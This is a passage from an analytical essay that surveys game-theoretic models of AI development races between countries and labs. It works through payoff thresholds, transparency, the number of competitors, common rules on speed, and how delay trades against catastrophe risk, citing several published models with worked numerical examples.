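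In the post's model, a side gets W if it wins with a controllable AI and −W if its rival does. The first side to build superintelligence loses control of it with probability p, and the resulting catastrophe gives each side −D. If nobody builds it, each side gets zero. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

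| Position of the country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − p)W − pD |
| Both restrain | 0 |
| Both race | −pD |
| It restrains while the rival races | −(1 − p)W − pD |

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when its payoff is below zero, which happens when

p > W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. So Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks losing control of the future would be no worse than winning the race would be good.

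How bad losing to the rival would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a country that races alone can't lose. Fear of a Chinese superintelligence therefore gives Americans no reason to race if they know China isn't building one. But the worse losing would be, the more confident a country must be that its rival will show restraint before doing the same. Let W = 100, D = 900 and p = 20 percent, and let losing be worth −100. Racing alone is then worth −100, mutual racing −180, and restraint against a racing rival −260. A country should restrain itself if it is more than 44 percent confident that its rival will too. If losing is worth −500 instead, it needs to be 71 percent confident. Aschenbrenner, whom the post quotes, considers an arms-control agreement extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be so easy and rewarding. Above the threshold, breaking out is no longer rewarding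 against a rival that complies, but fear that the rival might break out first can still start a race.

The value of zero for mutual restraint is only a choice of scale if W and D measure gains and losses from wherever restraint leads. People usually measure them from the present, and restraint could lead somewhere better or worse. If its result is worth V compared with the present, the threshold becomes

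p > (W − V) / (W + D).

Again let W = 100 and D = 900. If restraint allows both countries to build safe AI later, and that prospect is worth 50 to each, the threshold falls from 10 to 5 percent. If a third country would use the time to build superintelligence, restraint might be worth −100, which would raise the threshold to 20 percent. A pause could also just postpone the race. If the later race carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, it is worth −45 to each country, and the threshold for racing alone now is 14.5 percent. Restraint is more attractive to a country that expects the pause to end in an agreement than to one that expects it to end in another race.

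A reader of the post objected that W could equal or exceed D, since a winner might control all the resources civilization ever reaches. If winning were nine times as good as catastrophe is bad, racing alone would be worthwhile until the risk of catastrophe exceeded 90 percent. The reader doubted that real decision-makers reason on this scale, but thought a similar argument could apply to them personally, since a leader who hopes AI will defeat ageing may be choosing between death and a very long life. The post's author replied that few government officials think about life extension, though heads of AI companies might. The risk at which racing stops being worthwhile could therefore be much higher for the head of an AI company than for the country where it operates.

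The reader also suggested that losing might not be so bad, because the winner would probably share many of the loser's values. Suppose second place is worth 20 instead of −100. Both countries then do better if both race than if both hold back, as long as the risk is below 6.25 percent. Between 6.25 and 10 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 percent it is still a stag hunt.

All these results assume that the first superintelligence prevents any later one from causing a catastrophe. If the loser can still finish its own system, a second racer adds to the danger, as in the earlier example with costs of 20 and 35. If each project carries an independent 20 percent risk, the total risk is 36 percent, and each country gets −324 when both race. A country that holds back while the other races gets −260, so restraint is again the dominant strategy.

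### A frontrunner and a laggard

One country usually leads, although it is simpler to assume equal rivals. Roussel and colleagues model a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Second place is therefore worth nothing when W = 1 and as much as first place when W = 0. C is the cost of losing control, which both countries bear.

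The frontrunner leads by a capability gap Δ. When both countries choose the same pace, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory. A country that races while its rival pauses does as well as if it had 0.15 more capability, but if it wins, it faces the 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both go at the same pace. A country whose rival pauses should also pause if

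C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))R − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)R − 1.

These conditions divide the possibilities into four strategic worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both countries race. In Trust, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table gives the values of C for each world in five cases. The baseline has two evenly matched countries, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and each other row changes one feature.

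| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | none | above 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | none | above 2.2 |
| Frontrunner has a 73 percent chance | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| Frontrunner has an 88 percent chance | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

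In the baseline, a country can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing against a paused rival. Racing remains tempting unless catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A smaller winner's advantage makes the extra chance of winning less valuable, so a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a pause stable. Uncertainty reduces the extra chance itself. When σ is 0.2, racing raises the chance of winning only to 68 percent. Confidence that superintelligence is within reach therefore encourages racing, even if opinions about its dangers stay the same.

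With a capability gap, a mutual pause requires a higher C than it does between equals. If the frontrunner has a 73 percent chance of winning at equal pace, it has little need to race, but the laggard can raise its own chance from 27 to 62 percent by racing alone. The gap also makes mutual racing unstable at a lower C, because the frontrunner has less to gain from it. If the frontrunner's chance at equal pace is 88 percent, it prefers to pause at any C above 1.4, even if the laggard races, because it keeps a 62 percent chance of winning and racing would risk catastrophe. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6.

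Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium, but they think there is more than there used to be, because governments and the public are taking loss of control more seriously. They point to the 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park later that year, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since. This is good evidence of wider concern but weak evidence about C, because a government can sign a declaration while giving up almost nothing, and we can't infer from any of these steps how much it would give up to avoid a catastrophe. American concern also can't produce a mutual pause unless Chinese leaders share it.

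The model gives both countries the same C and treats each as a single decision-maker. It also ends the race when one country succeeds, so it leaves out the added danger from a loser that keeps going. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to leave less room for a moratorium.

### Two companies and an advancing safety threshold

Competitors can do much more than make a single choice between racing and pausing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change speed at any moment, choosing any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). As before, g is the speed of safety research, and α and β measure how strongly a company's profit responds to its own capability and to its rival's.

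Suppose that the two companies are level with each other and with safety, that the discount rate is r, and that the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant h. If they both pace themselves at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. For each dollar of current annual profit, each company is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Each company is then worth

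1 / (r + h − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which gives the condition stated earlier, h > (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate cancels out.

If α = 20 percent a year, β = 10 percent and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 5 percent, as in the earlier example. With r = 15 percent and a hazard of 7.5 percent a year, each company is worth 10 times its current annual profit under pacing and 8 times under racing. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real company.

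Below 5 percent, pacing can't last. A company that races is sure of at least as much profit as it would make if both raced, and it faces no more danger, because the danger depends only on the faster company's speed. If that guaranteed outcome is worth more to the company than pacing, no promise or threat from its rival will keep it at the slower speed.

Permanent racing by both companies remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 10 percent in the example. This cutoff doesn't depend on β because a rival that always races reduces the leader's profit by the same amount whatever the leader does. By slowing to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is larger than the growth it gives up, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival never will.

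Between 5 and 10 percent, both pacing and racing are equilibria, and what a company gains by slowing down depends on what its rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh calculate an example with a leader that starts exactly at the safety threshold and a follower slightly behind. If the follower will pace once it catches up, the leader's restraint brings permanent safety. If the follower will keep racing, the leader gets only a short safe period, loses its lead, and does about 1.5 percent worse than if it had raced from the start. Even that small loss could easily be enough to keep a company racing, although both would do better under pacing.

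Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent, because companies give up less growth when they wait for safety. Patience doesn't affect the cutoffs if the hazard is constant. If the hazard increases as capability gets further ahead of safety, patient companies have more reason to pace themselves, because they care more about the later, more dangerous years of a race.

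How far capabilities are already ahead of safety also matters, because a pause doesn't immediately remove the hazard from that gap. With the numbers above, two evenly matched companies do better to pause if safety research will catch up in less than about two years, and to race on if it will take longer. So the model supports restraint most strongly before capabilities have moved far beyond safety. A company that thinks this has already happened could accept all the model's assumptions and still decide to race.

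### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far a company has advanced. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it. In this version, capabilities are visible, earn profits and create risk only once they are deployed. Both companies play grim trigger, which means they race permanently once they discover a defection.

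The defector can race undetected for the whole lag. When the rival finally responds at full speed, it can stop the gap from growing but can't close it. After a lag of length L, the defector therefore keeps a lead of (1 − g)L for as long as both companies survive. In the example with a hazard of 7.5 percent, defection is worth

13.3 − 5.3e^(−0.075L)

times current annual profit. With no lag this is 8, the same as mutual racing and less than the 10 from pacing. It reaches 10 when the lag is about 6.3 years, and with any longer lag pacing collapses.

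A lag of six years is far longer than any company keeps a model to itself, but the limit depends heavily on the hazard. At 5.5 percent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is only about one year. At 9 percent it is 14 years, and above 10 percent pacing can survive any lag. The limit would also be shorter in a faster industry, falling from 6.3 years to between seven and eight months if profits, discounting and hazard all moved ten times as fast.

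Even a very dangerous race can continue, though. In the version with a lag, both companies racing is an equilibrium at every level of hazard, meaning neither gains by changing only its own plan at the outset. A company that slows down alone loses profit without reducing the danger, because its rival still pushes capabilities beyond safety.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They mention outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff from the research organization METR. If an evaluator reports a secret sprint as it happens, the rival can respond before it gains the company much of a lead. Each company then has less to gain from sprinting and less reason to fear that the other will.

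The value of this transparency depends on how much a hidden lead is worth. In the example, a year of secret racing leaves the defector with profits about 5 percent higher than if its rival had kept level. Profits there change smoothly with capability, and neither company can shut the other out for good. This may fairly describe two firms that sell similar products. If secret racing could instead produce a decisive lead, a much shorter lag would make defection profitable.

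## The case that all would gain from restraint but none will slow down alone

Competitors can agree that a race is bad for all of them and still keep racing. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the extra safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure, in which a developer's costs don't reflect all the harm its product could do. Countries face a similar trade-off when they think others aren't taking comparable precautions.

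### How much safety a competitor gives up

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that leaves every team with nothing.

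In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity therefore plays the same role as the first-mover advantage in the RAND model. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of catastrophe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

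s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1. Safety falls when losing is more painful, when there are more teams, and when cutting corners is a more effective way to win.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety (s = 1), each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 0.5. But they can't stay there without an agreement, because a team that drops to s = 0.9 while its rival remains at 1 raises its chance of winning to about 60 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54.

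If a team knows only its own capability, it chooses more safety the more capable it is, because it can be safer and still have a good chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, overtaking the leader would be too risky for the runner-up to want to try. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's AI has only a 20 percent chance of being safe.

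The table gives the risk of catastrophe, calculated from these formulas, for six races.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
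| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 percent | 1 percent | 22 percent |

In a two-team race with public capabilities and μ = 2, halving enmity lowers the risk from 42 to 23 percent, while increasing the number of teams to five raises it to 67 percent. The one exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk occurs when μ = 5 and teams know only their own capabilities. Going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

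Competitors can also lower enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by each competitor to donate part of its profits if it wins. If the two teams in the table's top row pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk again falls from 42 to 23 percent. The effect is smaller if they value the causes less. The paper suggests that the promise take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that nobody gives anything up alone. It acknowledges that a winner might become powerful enough to break the promise.

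### Whether it helps to know how far a rival has got

In every row of the table, the race is safest, or as safe as possible, when no developer knows anything about anyone's progress, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. But developers do know something about their own progress. Whether the race is safer if they also know about their rivals' depends, in the table, on enmity and μ.

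Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the danger of a race also depends on how much luck affects who wins. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let a state with a lower score win sometimes, and use m, the race's decisiveness, to measure how much the score matters. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when m = 1, 73 percent when m = 5 and 88 percent when m = 10. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety gains a state more.

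Public information leads states to compete less when it shows they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply when it shows they are close. In the main example, it is riskier than private information only when m is above 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins more than about 77 percent of the time. At lower values of m, public information is safer because it stops weak states from gambling on a race they are unlikely to win.

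Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in the Cold War. In the 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but hid how few they had. The US Air Force thought America was far behind, so the United States built missiles quickly. When Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed everyone that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret, and no rival hurried to match them.

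These cases illustrate the model but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness. The missile build-up also shows that the United States built more weapons, but it doesn't show that the country took less care with each one.

Decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters, can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast when a bomb would be ready. Spending rose, and the Manhattan Project later went ahead with its first test even though Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, publishing each developer's progress will be most useful early and most dangerous near the end, when developers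 know what works and small leads matter more.

Knowledge of a rival's progress helps enforce an agreement, but without one it can make close rivals less careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams and Emery-Xu's states instead choose their safety once and have no agreement to protect, though Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information can help when states can make their behaviour depend on what others do.

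### Racing for a prize that isn't worth the risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser runs dangerous tests too. If the loser's caution matters as much as the winner's, each state's own caution protects it less, so each is less cautious. When states don't know anyone's capabilities and regard losing as no better than catastrophe, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's choice mattered. In the earlier example with shared costs of 20 and 35, by contrast, a second racer had a reason to hold back because it added to the total danger. Here the second developer only reduces the first one's control over the same danger.

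More competitors make this problem worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level, but firms race even above that level. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this is because a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

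Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI. The race carries a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that would cost each firm's owners 900, and a safe win is worth 100. Even the firm that reaches AGI can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue still expects −180. If it races with a one-in-five chance of winning, it expects −164, so it loses less by racing.

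The comparison assumes that the fifth firm adds almost no danger. If the firm raised the risk by more than about 1.7 percentage points, dropping out would be better. A small firm in a crowded field can plausibly believe that its project makes no difference, but that belief is less plausible for one of the two or three leading laboratories.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but raises the risk of catastrophe only when the number of firms is above a critical level. Below that level, extra resources lower the risk because firms can use them to increase safety as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

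Their model gives another explanation for why executives call for regulation while investing billions in AI. Andreessen compares these executives to bootleggers, who profited from Prohibition. Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Either motive would lead to the same public statements, so we can't tell from the statements alone which motive an executive has.

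Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to go first. Two players are close to deploying AGI, and the first to deploy takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 900. The leader expects 80 − 180 − 10 = −110 and the follower expects −180. Leading is better by 70, and the difference would be the same if a catastrophe cost each player 9,000, because both bear the loss.

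Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. With these numbers, a player prefers to lead whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above 237.5, and for the two players together only above 462.5. A worse catastrophe raises the last two thresholds but not the first, so it enlarges the suicide region.

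In the RAND model, by contrast, a larger shared loss can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race has begun, and the preemption model a race already under way. But the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant to the decision only if a rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI even when the player waits. Suppose instead that if the player waits, the rival deploys later, with a 90 percent chance of safety. The follower then expects −90, better than the leader's −110, so the player should wait. If the loss from catastrophe were only 100, leading would be worth 50 and waiting −10, so the player should lead.

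Players are more tempted to go first when they are overconfident about the safety of their own AI. If a player thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, leading reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 90. A player that fears catastrophe more therefore has a stronger reason to lead. If each player thinks its own AI is the safer one, both have this extra reason to hurry.

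Tan also expects monitoring to help while a rival is far from AGI, but to set off a sprint when the rival gets close. This agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings on decisive races.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan quantifies the gap between what helps all the labs and what helps one of them. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe during that time.

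The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI is, how fast it is improving, and how much the labs know about safety. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spends more time running dangerous models. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that halves its research share finishes only four months later, in 22 months instead of 18.

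Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard summed over the whole takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent risk corresponds to an H of 1.39. At racing speed V is 0.083, so an extra month for all three labs would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

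To see why the labs don't take that month, suppose three labs are each worth 100 on their own and compete for a commercial prize of 300. If each is equally likely to win, each has a total stake of 200. The discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent a month. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, and the contest sensitivity, κ, measures by how much. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent.

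Under a common rule, all three labs arrive a month later, so nobody's chance of winning the prize changes. Each lab loses only 0.25 percent of its stake to discounting, and the cumulative hazard falls by V. The labs should accept the extra month whenever

V > r.

A lab that slows down alone loses the same 0.25 percent, but its chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. This costs it 5, or 2.5 percent of its stake. In return it removes only its own third of the hazard, since its rivals keep going at the same speed. The delay is worthwhile for the lab only if V/3 is more than 2.75 percent, which means that V must be more than about 8.3 percent. With N labs, and with π standing for the prize's share of the industry's total value (here 0.5), the condition is

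V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle. For a racing lab, the term Nr is 0.75 percent and the contest term is 7.5 percent, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, 33 times the 0.25 percent hurdle under a common rule. When the value of a month lies between the two hurdles, all the labs would gain from slowing down together, but none will slow down alone.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

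The table shows what happens when the labs follow a common rule, when the contest changes, and when there are more or fewer labs.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Arriving first matters half as much (κ halved) | 8 percent | 29 months | 49 percent |
| Arriving first matters twice as much (κ doubled) | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
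| Two labs race | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Four or five labs race | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the 50 percent research share. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would devote that share to research, but used no data on how strongly AI customers reward early arrival. So the model's match with the assumed speed isn't evidence that the contest is this intense. The comparisons are more informative. Halving κ lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, so the conclusion depends heavily on how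 much arriving first is worth.

Without a contest, each lab has a one-in-three chance of the prize whenever it arrives. The labs still go faster than a common rule would allow because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Ending the contest lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, and making the labs account for the whole hazard lowers it by another 6 percentage points. By this calculation, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent.

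The contest accounts for less of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first. Labs that counted all the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize would spend 3.1 percent of their compute on research and face a 33 percent risk. Ending the contest would then remove only the last 27 percentage points, or 39 percent of the gap, compared with 91 percent when the contest is removed first. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. Neither 91 nor 39 percent is the true share, because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

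The contest matters less when the race is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. If it isn't, the calibration fails, because at a risk below about 12 percent the labs would spend more than half their compute on research even without a contest.

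The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month for two labs to 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from, and its own restraint removes a smaller part of the industry's hazard. Gan assumes that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may not race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all find, using different models, that a race with fewer competitors is usually safer.

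The common rule's 0.06 percent is close to a halt in capability research. Labs can still reach the end of the takeoff period in 69 months only because computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in that time. In practice, companies might buy fewer chips if they had to nearly stop that research, and development would take even longer. A rule that allowed no more than a year of delay would be easier to imagine, but would leave the risk at 47 percent.

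### When one lab slows down alone

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three labs restrains itself and the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab restrains | Risk if all follow the same limit | Part of the reduction achieved by one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent | 6 percent | 27 percent |
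| 5 percent | 44 percent | 65 percent | 40 percent | 28 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 68 percent | 52 percent | 30 percent |

If one lab out of three slows down alone, it achieves a little less than a third of the risk reduction that a common rule would. That is still a large reduction, from 75 to 57 percent in the top row, but it leaves the lab worse off. With each lab's own value at 100 and the prize at 300, Gan's formulas give each lab an expected payoff of about 48 when all three race and 158 under the common rule. A lab that adopts the common rule's pace alone gets about 38, because although it is more likely to survive, its chance of winning the prize falls to about 1 percent. Its rivals' payoffs more than double, to just over 100 each.

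The common rule is just as hard to keep by promises alone. If two labs follow it and the third spends 50 percent of its compute on research, the third can expect a payoff of about 224. Each lab can expect 158 if all three follow the rule and 48 if all three race, while a lab that follows the rule alone can expect 38. The payoffs are in the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma.

A racing lab loses little by slowing down slightly, because it has already chosen the speed at which small changes make almost no difference to its own payoff. In Gan's model, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced would lower a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 2.5 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by about one point. These effects nearly cancel out for the lab, while its rivals gain from both.

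Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about leading by example. In their model, a firm that can credibly commit to a slower, safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If one of three labs that start level holds back slightly, the others slow down too when the prize is worth more than three times a lab's own value, and speed up when it is worth less. In Gan's example the prize is worth exactly three times that value, so rivals respond only to larger steps. A company therefore can't assume that others will follow unless it knows how much they value the lead.

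Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the temptation to race either. If all three labs raised the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, they would use all the rest for capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. This is why Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race.

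### What would happen if labs published everything

If every lab in Gan's model immediately publishes all its capability findings, average research falls to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule, without any limit on speed. Publishing removes both reasons to race. All the labs work from the same frontier, so moving faster no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also moves the whole industry forward, so the lab takes into account all the danger it adds.

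Horowitz supports open models partly for the sake of innovation, but in Gan's model openness makes the labs almost stop working on capabilities.

Real open-source releases are far from this ideal. A lab that publishes six months late keeps a six-month lead, and a lab that can build privately on the shared findings still has a reason to hurry. Each lab would gain by withholding its best results, so somebody would have to enforce publication. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings. The catastrophe in the model comes from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so the calculation also omits people who might deliberately misuse published models.

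### When delay stops helping

Gan's comparison depends on V being positive. At racing speed, an extra month of safety learning lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8 percent, while an extra month with dangerous models raises it by 2.6 percent. If the labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, waiting would only add exposure to dangerous models. V would then be negative at every speed, and there would be no reason to slow development, even through a common rule.

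A faster takeoff also makes delay less valuable, because it concentrates the same danger in fewer months. With a takeoff period of nine months, the loss from an extra month's exposure rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, while the benefit from learning hardly changes. If κ stays at 0.075, the labs spend 95 percent of their compute on research. A shared rule would still lower the risk from 77 to about 10 percent, so the labs have just as much reason to want an agreement, but even less reason to slow down alone.

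Gan estimates the rate of safety learning from another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a system of government limits on risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and also assumes that labs learn as much from a month of safety research at the beginning, when they have weaker models to study, as they do near the end. Aschenbrenner would save the delay for the end because he expects the later months to be more useful. If he is right, labs would learn less about safety during the near-halt at 0.06 percent than Gan calculates, and the best common rule would allow faster progress early on.

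## What slowing down costs and what it buys

A slower pace would postpone AI's benefits as well as its dangers, even if every competitor kept to a common rule. We can see whether a delay is worthwhile for everyone by ignoring rivalry and assuming that one decision-maker sets the launch date for the whole world. In this example, AI is worth 1 if it arrives safely and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, launching now has an expected value of 0.8. At a discount rate of 3 percent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the chance of a safe arrival rises to at least 0.8 × 1.03 = 0.824, which means the risk of catastrophe must fall from 20 percent to 17.6 percent or lower.

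With a discount rate r and a starting risk p, a year's delay has to lower the risk by at least

r(1 − p).

The table gives the highest risk after a year at which the delay still pays.

| Starting risk | Discount rate of 1 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.05 percent | 2.15 percent | no reduction is enough |
| 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 7.3 percent | 3.7 percent |
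| 20 percent | 19.2 percent | 17.6 percent | 14.4 percent |
| 50 percent | 49.5 percent | 48.5 percent | 46.5 percent |
| 75 percent | 74.75 percent | 74.25 percent | 73.25 percent |

Delay loses little when the starting risk is high, because the benefits it postpones would probably never have arrived. At a 3 percent discount rate, a one-year delay has to remove more than half of a 5 percent risk to be worthwhile, but only a thirty-third of a 50 percent risk.

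This calculation overstates the loss from waiting because it assigns no value to life during the year of delay. If a year of ordinary life is worth half as much as a year with safe AI, the risk has to fall only from 20 to 19.1 percent to justify the delay. A catastrophe would also destroy that ordinary life, so the required reduction depends on how much people value their present lives.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

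*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. Another year of AI therefore raises consumption by 10 percent, while the extinction risk is an expected loss worth 6 percent of consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive. The society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times average consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

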